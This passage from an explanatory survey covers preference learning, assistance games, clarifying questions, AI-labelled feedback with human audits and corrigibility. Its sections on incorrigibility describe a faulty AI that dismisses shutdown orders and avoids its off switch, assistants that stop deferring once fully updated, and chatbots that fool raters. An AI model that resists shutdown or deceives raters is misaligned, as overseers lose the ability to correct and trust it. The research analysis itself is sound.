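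For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination did as well as the best single type and clearly better than the average one. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it was average or worse. In an earlier experiment with HalfCheetah, every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type there, and mixtures that included them did worse. So it may be better to choose sources carefully than to use all of them.

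Averaging also hides conflict. If one model gives an action a very high score and another gives it a very low one, the average is about the same as if both scores were neutral. Weighting by certainty doesn't solve this, because a model can assign high certainty to a wrong score. The researchers generated all the evidence from the game's true reward or from agents trained on it, so they couldn't test what happens when people have the same bias in everything they do.

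### Errors that both sources share

A conflict between sources shows that something is wrong, but it can't reveal errors that the sources share. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10% of the time about a yes-or-no preference. If their errors are independent, they disagree 18% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong only about 1% of the time. If all their errors have the same causes, they never disagree and are still wrong 10% of the time.

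Suppose Alice wrongly believes that avocado toast contains something she is allergic to. She will ask for cake and choose it every time. MIRD will rule out toast because it keeps to what the sources agree on, and a robot using it will have no reason to ask her about toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The more a method relies on agreement, the less it can protect against errors that both sources share. Looking around Alice's kitchen wouldn't help the robot either, because the same false belief would have kept her from buying avocados.

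## Assistants that weigh asking a question against acting at once

The agents in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' toy kitchen kept their options open but had no way to ask Alice anything. DemPref's robot could ask questions, but it did nothing else until it had no more worth asking. An assistant in somebody's home must constantly choose between asking questions and doing useful work. For example, while someone unpacks the shopping, it could ask what is for dinner, or wash the vegetables and watch whether the person reaches for the rice or the pasta.

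### One reward that only the person knows

An assistance game puts all these choices into one plan. It has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The assistant starts with a belief over rewards and learns more from what the person does. Researchers first called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains that they changed the name because "cooperative" already means something else in game theory.

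Both players try to maximize the same expected total,

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the moves of the human and the assistant, θ describes what the person wants, and γ gives slightly less weight to later rewards. The person can use θ to choose a move. The assistant can use only what it has seen so far.

In the formula, asking a question is a move like any other, and there is no separate stage for feedback. A question takes a little of the person's time and may improve every later move. Washing the vegetables earns some reward under almost any θ, and it gives the assistant time to watch. The person may also choose moves partly to teach, for example by putting the rice on the counter early.

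Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this setup removes an incentive for deception. A chatbot trained on people's ratings can score well by fooling the raters, but an assistant in this game gains nothing from work that only looks finished. The argument holds if training can measure the true reward, which is much easier in a game than in ordinary life.

Planning well is computationally difficult because the assistant has to consider everything it might come to believe after every possible series of moves. Earlier work handled fewer than 20 possible goals, in a small grid where people wanted things like lemons or gemstones.

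### A building partner in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger game based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. The world is a grid of 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house to be built. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the grid and lose a point for each wrong one. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant can't store a probability for each.

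Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to produce a useful assistant. The assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could give an assistant an incentive to stop the person from building. Even their best version built only 7% of the house.

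AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from deciding how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and the search uses both predictions.

The researchers needed a simulated person for the assistant to practise with. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, and trained a network to imitate them. The network built too slowly, so the researchers added some planning. Simulated people that only tried to maximize their points built faster than real players and predicted their actions poorly.

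The table shows how different assistants did with the final simulated person, on houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions the person needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what the person will do next and does it | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

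The fine-tuned assistant had little data to learn from, because an expert helped in only half of the 18 sessions. AssistanceZero could practise with the simulated person for as long as it needed. The researchers did not compare it with full training on human comparisons, because it is hard to judge whether a single step left is more helpful than a step up.

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when they built alone. The players were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and broke the other excess blocks.

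This assistant learned by watching and by being corrected. It could only move around, place blocks and break blocks, so it never had to decide whether a question was worth asking.

### Working out what a question is worth

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this decision in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. It has a language model carry out these steps:

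1. Propose several things the user might mean, and score how well each fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
2. Draft some possible questions and something to do if no question is worth asking.
3. For each question, simulate the answer a user with each intent would give, update the probabilities, and work out what to do next.
4. Estimate how good each result would be, and subtract the cost to the user of reading the question and answering it.
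5. Ask the best question if it is worth more than acting at once, and go back to step 1 with the real answer. Otherwise, act.

Suppose someone asks a travel assistant for "a nice hotel near the conference". The assistant estimates an 80% chance that they want somewhere quiet and a 20% chance that they want somewhere central. Booking the right hotel scores 10 points, booking the wrong one scores nothing, and asking a question loses 1 point. If the assistant books the quiet hotel at once, its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it asks first, it will book the right hotel and score 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask. If the chance that they want somewhere quiet were 95%, the expected score for booking at once would be 9.5, so it should book without asking.

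This changes if the user can correct a mistake afterwards. If a correction also costs 1 point, booking first at 80% is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8.

| Chance of "quiet" | Book, with no second chance | Ask first | Book, and change it if the user objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9 | 9.95 |

Booking first is better here because the user has to say something only when the assistant is wrong. This holds only if a wrong booking does no other harm. If a wrong booking also lost a deposit worth 5 points, booking first would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8, and the assistant should ask.

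DemPref's information gain measure does not account for the stakes. If an assistant were 80% sure of the answer to "Quiet or central?", it would gain the same 0.72 bits by asking, whether or not the booking could be cancelled for free.

Like DemPref, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and it simulates answers only from users whose intents it has already proposed. If the user wants a swimming pool and REVOIR has not proposed that, the chance of discovering it adds nothing to the estimated value of asking. But a user who is asked a question can reply in their own words, and the language model can then add pools to the list of intents. The travel assistant that compared two photographs could not do this.

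### How well REVOIR did

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has a different answer for each version of the film. The assistant's first answer ended the conversation in one setting, while the user could correct it in the other. An AI judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One comparison method differs from REVOIR only in scoring questions by information gain. In the rows for REVOIR and this variant, the assistant could use the most words before the researchers applied a penalty.

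| Method | Questions when the first answer was final | Score | Questions and corrections when the user could correct it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ordinary reasoning prompt | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Rephrase the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

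When corrections were possible, REVOIR needed less input from the user, as the hotel example suggests it should, while the other methods that asked questions needed more. Its answers were not clearly better than theirs, so its main benefit here was fewer interruptions. On two larger models, it gave more accurate answers than the ordinary reasoning prompts when the first answer was final.

Thinking longer did not make ordinary models better at asking clarifying questions. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, it asked fewer, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that these models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer, without checking whether they have understood the question.

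An assistant can also avoid choosing between asking and guessing by answering for several meanings at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did this, for example by listing the actors from four versions of a film. With more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the judge didn't mark answers down for length. This approach works for film trivia but not for tasks like booking a hotel, where the assistant has to settle on one meaning.

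In the second test, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Some users were familiar, meaning their preferences were in the examples or training data, and others were new.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
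| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of users' preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Knows the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, while the fine-tuned assistant satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The figures for the other assistants come from an earlier paper, where they could ask questions while cooking. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

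The examples are the most relevant part for combining the two kinds of evidence, because they gave REVOIR information about what other people had wanted. For new users, this added 6.5 percentage points without any more questions. How REVOIR represented its beliefs mattered even more. When it had no examples and weighed complete sets of preferences, it satisfied only 33–36%, about the same as an ordinary reasoning prompt. It reached about 50% only when it kept a separate probability for each preference. So calculating the value of a question helps little if the assistant represents what the user might want poorly.

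Language models played all the users in both tests. As a check on the first test, nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But the simulated user accepted seven of the 15 answers that people found unsatisfactory, so it may have missed many failures that would annoy a real person. REVOIR kept its advantage in a test where the simulated user answered one question in five with unhelpful replies like "I don't remember exactly."

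### Teaching models what to ask

REVOIR relies on what a language model has already learned about people. Generative Active Task Elicitation, an early example of this approach, has a language model interview people about what they want. Later researchers have tried to train models to ask better questions.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with profiles of film viewers that a language model had written from the viewers' past ratings. They removed one detail at a time, starting with the most specific, and had a model write a question that would recover each detail. They then trained a smaller model to ask the right question for each partly empty profile. It learned to ask general questions, such as which genres someone likes, before asking about particular directors. This method uses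 people's past ratings to teach a model how to ask for feedback, but only simulated users answered the model's questions.

A later experiment included both real and simulated users. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid some of the details in descriptions of photographs. A model with 8 billion parameters questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. Training raised this share from 28% to 78%. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

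The researchers then had 76 people describe a photograph and answer as many questions as they liked before the assistant produced an image. People answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained model's final images were closer to the photograph. Each round with the trained model took about a minute and a half less, although people read and wrote more words in total.

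This is better evidence than simulated conversations, but it leaves out some of the hardest parts of the problem. The participants could see exactly what they wanted throughout, while real users are often unsure what they want. The training also weighted every hidden detail equally, so the model had no reason to ask first about those that mattered most. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they stopped too early with simulated users and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

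Other models ask too much. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave models tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's ranking was incomplete. If the same apartment is best however the gap is filled, the model doesn't need to ask. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of 4,320 tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it could have acted at once, as were 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors.

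The two tests gave the models very different instructions, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that reasoning models ask too little. Li and colleagues told the models to choose between acting, asking and proposing a change to the request, which may have drawn attention to the possibility of asking. In one comparison, GPT-6-Astra got both tasks in a matched pair right 77% of the time, but 98% of the time when the researchers spelled out what each type of response had to contain. A model's tendency to ask may therefore depend heavily on the prompt, which is a reason to calculate the value of a question explicitly.

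But that calculation still depends on the model's judgement of what matters. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, asked 11 open models which pieces of information were worth pursuing for various purposes. For most pairs of models, the answers had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.6. For example, several models judged an argument about multi-party systems well worth pursuing in a discussion of collectivism, while three others judged it worthless. Two assistants built on different models could therefore interview the same person and form different pictures of them, without either detecting what it had failed to ask.

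### Sure of the wrong reward

Assistance games appealed to safety researchers partly because an uncertain assistant has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the travel assistant estimates an 80% chance that a booking is worth 10 points and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Booking at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4 points. If the user knows which case it is and can veto a bad booking, the expected value rises to 8, so the assistant waits for the user's decision. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general result of this kind.

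Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the result assumes the assistant's beliefs are correct. In his example, an AI plays a game where it can take a safe action worth 1 point or a gamble. The gamble is worth 2 points in half of all games and −50 in the other half. The person knows which kind of game it is and tells the AI what to do. But in 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI counts the −50 as +54.

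The faulty AI estimates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it gambles whatever the person says. In 5% of games, the AI has the fault and the gamble is a disaster. These games lower the average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the other games can raise it.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. Switching off is worth 0, which is less than anything the faulty AI expects from carrying on. The AI assumes that people usually give the best instruction and occasionally give a random one. Stopping is a mistake under every reward it considers, so it treats the order to stop as one of the random ones. This is another case of circularity.

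The person in Carey's game comes out ahead if programmers force the AI to shut down when told to, earning 0.9 points on average by always asking for the safe action and shutting the AI down if it gambles. But this works only if the AI can't avoid the situation in which the switch is available, because a faulty AI that can avoid it will. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut down and do nothing useful. Making it indifferent to shutdown is fragile, since it will avoid the switch for even the smallest benefit.

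Sign errors are rare, but Carey argues that a wrong starting belief could cause the same problem. So could a list of rewards that leaves something out. The travel assistant that never considered pools might treat every later complaint about the hotel as a slip by the user.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference, that an assistant that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask which colour humans prefer, but not whether they want paperclips at all.

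### Replies to the objection

If the assistant has learned a person's preferences perfectly, it may not matter that it stops deferring, because deferring would not improve anything. This answers the argument about full updating only if the assistant's list of possible rewards included the true one from the start, so the dispute still depends on Carey's objection.

Assistants could consider a much wider range of rewards. Carey thought this was impractical, because the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and nobody can compute with all possible values. Language models have made this somewhat easier. REVOIR doesn't need a fixed list of intents, since it can propose new ones after every reply. But the same model proposes the intents, simulates the answers and judges the results, so a blind spot could affect all three steps.

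Even with the right list, the assistant needs to understand why someone is telling it to stop. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant in such a game will never keep running when an attentive person would stop it, provided that four conditions hold. Two of them are that the person never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed and that the assistant knows what the person has observed. Both can fail in practice, because people sometimes stop a machine for no good reason and sometimes have seen something that it hasn't.

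The remaining option is to stop relying on uncertainty. Carey wanted an AI that would obey a shutdown order as long as one small, carefully checked part of it worked. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes something similar. It proves that an agent maximizing a single reward can't meet all the standard requirements for accepting correction in every situation, for example when it could tamper with its own reward. The proposed agent has several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first. The task reward counts only when choosing among actions that the safety rewards allow. A sign error in the task reward would no longer make the agent resist shutdown, but an error in the safety rewards still could.

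The theory paper *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that an assistant can be impossible to steer even when the true goal is on its list of possible goals. Suppose a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, A or B, and have stacked two blocks. For A, the next block has to go at the side. For B, they need to add one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

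The robot assumes that the person is building without trying to send it any message. Someone who wants A will always place the next block at the side, and someone who wants B will do so half the time. If the robot starts with probability p for A and sees a block go to the side, its new probability is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

If p is 0.3, this comes to only 0.46, so the robot still completes B. Placing the block on top would only make the robot more confident in B. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, someone who wants A has no move that will get it built.

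The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could show it more clearly by placing the block on top, so the robot can conclude that a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing move, a robot that assumes this learns the goal in one step, however sure it was beforehand. But someone who wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot may get A. The remedy also doesn't help in Carey's case, because it requires the true goal to be among those the robot is considering.

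In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant doesn't need a correct list because it plays the game many times and sees the actual reward after each round, so it can learn which responses work. The researchers give efficient methods by which the person and the assistant will eventually earn at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage. But outside such a game, an assistant rarely sees the true reward and has to interpret what the person says and does about the result.

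Easy corrections offer more modest protection. Suppose the travel assistant is 95% sure of what its user wants, but in cases like this it is right only 60% of the time. If the booking can't be corrected, the assistant will still book at once, expecting 9.5 points but getting 6 on average, when asking would have earned 9. If the user can correct a wrong booking at a loss of 1 point, booking at once earns an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. The assistant is just as overconfident, but the user can object without waiting for it to doubt itself. This protection fails if the booking can't be undone, or if the assistant, like Carey's faulty AI, is so sure of itself that it dismisses the correction.

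## Language models that label most of the data and send the doubtful cases to people

Training a language model on comparisons usually takes tens of thousands of human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Another language model can judge the comparisons quickly and cheaply. It has learned a lot about what people like from its training text and earlier users' feedback, and developers can give it written instructions about what they want. It will sometimes be wrong, so several methods have a model label most of the comparisons and send only the doubtful ones to people.

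### Labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model judge which of two answers was less harmful, using one of 16 written principles drawn at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of the model's labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, and then used reinforcement learning as usual.

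Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. This was partly because the crowdworkers who gave those labels had favoured evasive answers, so the older assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. The crowdworkers in the new test had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, which counted against the older assistant.

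Too much training on the AI labels made the assistant preachy, and it told many users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers noticed this when they read its answers, and they rewrote some of the principles, which seemed to help. They warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a system that nobody has observed thoroughly.

Constitutional AI divides the work by subject, with people judging helpfulness and a model judging harmlessness. Later methods select individual comparisons for a person to look at.

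### How RLTHF finds doubtful labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, introduced a method whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It starts with a set of unlabelled comparisons and goes through these steps:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o reads a description of the task and of what makes a good answer, then labels every comparison. For summaries of Reddit posts, the description listed six qualities, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post.
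2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The method subtracts the score of the answer labelled worse from the score of the answer labelled better, and ranks the pairs by this gap.
4. People label a batch of pairs near the bottom of the ranking. The method reverses the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with large gaps. It skips many of the pairs in between, where the AI labels are less reliable. The method then goes back to step 3.

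After the last round, the reward model labels the whole dataset, which developers can use to train a new language model.

The ranking works because a reward model learns the patterns that most of its labels share. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but misses an invented detail in one. A reward model that has learned to reward accuracy may score that summary two points below its rival. By the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, it then gives GPT-4o's label only a 12% chance of being right. A gap near zero can also mean that neither answer has anything the reward model has learned to reward. The method is a form of active querying, but it looks for likely mistakes instead of the most informative answers.

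### What the tests found

Xu and colleagues used existing human comparisons from two public datasets instead of collecting new ones. HH-RLHF has 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers revealed the existing label for a pair only when the method selected that pair for human labeling.

Accuracy in these tests is the share of unseen pairs on which the reward model matched the reference labels. It rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF with human labels for 6% of the data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR with 7%. The researchers ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset, so human labels covered about a quarter of the pairs in that sample.

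Choosing the same number of pairs at random helped much less. RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that random selection gained only about one percentage point on HH-RLHF. About three-quarters of GPT-4o's labels were already correct, so most randomly chosen human labels matched them.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained only to imitate example answers.

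| Labels used in training | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did slightly better than full human labelling. Xu and colleagues think this is because it leaves out noisy labels.

People's labels were essential, but they had little effect unless the method gave them extra weight. In tests on HH-RLHF that started with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, accuracy began at 75.0%. It reached 75.7% after five rounds with no human labels, 75.8% with human labels but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels, and 87.7% with the full method. Spreading the human labels over several rounds also worked better than collecting them all at once, by up to 4.2 percentage points.

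The researchers altered the "human" labels used in all these tests. They trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. They did this because both datasets contain many human errors, which tend to be in the pairs that RLTHF sends to people. The change probably corrected more labels than it spoiled, since a language model trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels had a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the originals.

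But the change also made the test easier. The altered labels follow patterns that a reward model can learn, and the simulated annotators always gave the reference answer, even on the hardest pairs. Real annotators would be less reliable, since InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed on ordinary pairs.

### Errors that never look doubtful

RLTHF can find mistakes that GPT-4o makes occasionally, because the reward model learns the right pattern from the other labels. But if GPT-4o makes the same mistake nearly every time, the reward model learns that mistake as the pattern, and RLTHF is likely to miss it.

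Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one, and the reward model treats all these pairs alike. It will learn a score gap that matches how often the labels favour each kind of answer.

| How often GPT-4o picks the long, wrong answer | Gap for the wrong labels | Gap for the right labels | Labels that look doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times | −1.4 | +1.4 | The 200 wrong ones |
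| 900 times | +2.2 | −2.2 | The 100 right ones |

When GPT-4o gets 900 of 1,000 labels wrong, the method ranks the wrong labels among the most reliable. People see only the 100 right labels and confirm them. Each confirmed label counts four times in the next round, but their total weight of 400 is still less than the 900 wrong labels. If GPT-4o had been wrong fewer than 800 times, the repeated human labels would have outweighed the wrong ones. If the 100 right labels are at the very bottom of the ranking, the method reverses them without human review, so all 1,000 labels are wrong.

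This is circularity again, because the labels that need checking determine which labels people check.

RLTHF's one safeguard is that people check a small sample of the confident labels before the first round. If they often disagree with the labels, the developer rewrites the instructions. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. That is enough to reveal that GPT-4o has badly misunderstood the task. But if a consistent error affected 2% of the confident labels, only about three of the 160 would contain it, and agreement would still be high.

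The experiments could detect some consistent errors because the researchers had a reference label for every test pair. If GPT-4o favoured long, wrong answers and the reference labels didn't, measured accuracy would fall. After RLTHF, about 10% of test pairs still didn't match their reference labels. Some of these may be errors of this kind, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many. A developer using RLTHF to avoid paying for human labels wouldn't have the reference labels needed to calculate accuracy.

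Accuracy measured this way can't reveal errors that GPT-4o shares with the people who labelled the data, because it counts their agreement as correct. Reversing labels may have hidden more of these errors. If a long, wrong answer fooled most but not all of the original annotators, a reward model trained on their labels would have predicted the majority's label and reversed the labels of those who got it right.

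### Where to look for errors

Research on choosing which comparisons people should make has produced mixed results. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judges who compared 100 items with known scores. Their best method, which borrows from chess tournaments, keeps a running score for each item and favours pairs that look evenly matched. Choosing pairs at random took more than 17,500 comparisons to beat the results this method achieved with fewer than 2,500. But the simulation had no text and no AI labels, so a comparison gave information about items outside the pair only through the scores.

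The advantage of choosing uncertain cases can disappear with real language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own answers, labelled by AI judges. Choosing the pairs by a measure of the model's uncertainty gave little or no improvement over choosing them at random, and each round of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. With one small model, however, choosing by uncertainty did prevent some runs from collapsing.

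This doesn't contradict the RLTHF result, because the two methods choose pairs for different purposes. Oh and colleagues were choosing new pairs to learn from, and a random pair from the model's own answers is usually informative enough. Xu and colleagues were looking for wrong labels in a dataset where most labels were right, so a random pair is seldom mislabeled.

A model's uncertainty is also a poor guide to its confident errors. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that predicted the preferences of many simulated people. They replaced 20% of its labels with the true ones, then scored how accurately the resulting labels represented each person, with 100 being perfect. For the 10% of people represented least accurately, replacing the labels that the model was least sure of gave scores of 81.8 to 82.5 across four datasets, while replacing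 random labels gave 81.7 to 82.3.

Ding and colleagues did better by consulting three other language models. If the small model gives answer A a probability p, and the other models give it an average probability of m, the expected error of the small model's label is

m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

When the small model gives A a probability of 50%, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the others predict. When it gives A 95% but the others give A only 30%, the expected error is 0.63. A method based on the small model's uncertainty would send the 50% case to a person first, while this method sends the 95% case first. This method raised the scores of the worst-served people to between 87.1 and 87.8.

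The preferences in this test were synthetic, and the method can find only errors that the other models don't share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different language models often make highly correlated errors.

Another approach looks for errors by comparing the reward model's judgments with people's. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on pairs that people had checked. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large unverified collection. Language models then labelled these, using human-checked pairs as examples. This can expose errors that the reward model makes confidently, as long as the human-checked pairs include a case of them.

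Most of the improvement came from human checking. In one round, it raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while having language models filter the data without human guidance raised it by 0.1. But when Liu and colleagues scaled the method up to tens of millions of pairs, they kept many existing labels because the reward model agreed with them, so an error shared by the labels and the reward model would go unnoticed.

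### What a random audit would add

In a random audit, people check labels chosen at random, including ones nobody has reason to doubt. Suppose 90% of the AI's labels look confident and 10% look doubtful. People check only the doubtful ones and find half of them wrong. If 5% of the confident labels are also wrong, the error rate for the whole dataset is 9.5%. If 15% of them are wrong, it is 18.5%. Checking only the doubtful labels can't distinguish these cases, but a random sample of 180 confident labels would contain about nine errors in the first case and 27 in the second.

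In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of audit on exam questions with known answers. They sorted GPT-5.5's answers into bands by the model's stated confidence, then checked a random sample from each band, in proportion to the band's size. With 200 checked answers, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. The method works even if the stated confidence is badly wrong, because confidence is used only to sort the answers into bands.

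A second AI was rarely a good substitute for human checkers, because people still have to measure how often it is wrong. Even under ideal conditions, only six of 56 pairings of models would have needed fewer human labels than having people check the answers directly.

An audit can also be combined with targeted checking. In Gao and colleagues' method, every item has some chance of a human check, and doubtful items have a higher chance. If doubtful labels have a 1 in 2 chance of being checked and confident labels have a 1 in 20 chance, each checked doubtful label counts twice and each checked confident label counts 20 times. This weighting corrects for the uneven selection, so the estimate is right on average however poor the AI's labels are. On a dataset of chatbot comparisons, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average human judgement to within roughly five percentage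 points. That is less than a tenth of the 9,700 or so human labels that RLTHF used on HH-RLHF.

Small audits are less reassuring than they seem. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a language model that labelled data from clinical trial documents. Experts reviewed the 40 labels with the lowest confidence and confirmed 87% of them. They also confirmed all 24 labels sampled at random from the rest. But if 12% of those remaining labels had been wrong, a sample of 24 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

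For RLTHF, the audit would have to continue throughout training and include the labels that the method reverses automatically. The developer might find, for example, that many of the wrong labels favour long answers, and could then rewrite the instructions, as Bai and colleagues did, or search for similar pairs, as Liu and colleagues did. Rare errors would still be hard to find, since an error that affects 1% of labels would appear only about twice in a sample of 200.

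An audit measures how often the labels differ from the auditors' judgements, so it can't catch mistakes the auditors also make. If they overlook factual errors in confident prose, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, they will approve labels that reward such errors. Giving auditors guidance and tools can help. When Liu and colleagues' annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. When they also had written guidance, search engines and AI tools for tasks such as running code, their work raised it by 3.2 points. But language models had drafted much of that guidance, so auditors who rely on it too heavily could repeat the errors they are supposed to find.

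## Whether an approximately right AI would correct its remaining errors

Audits rely on people to find an AI's errors. This would be much easier if the AI were corrigible, meaning disposed to help people find and correct its errors. Some researchers think that even an AI with only a rough idea of people's values could be corrigible, and would become more so over time. If they are right, Armstrong and Gorman's loop only has to start with values that are close enough to accurate.

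An online reference entry, *Corrigibility*, requires only that the AI not interfere when people try to correct it. An AI that is corrigible in a stronger sense would rebuild its shutdown button if something destroyed it. Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word in the broadest of these senses. His corrigible AI helps people work out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control.

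### Why a rough start might be enough

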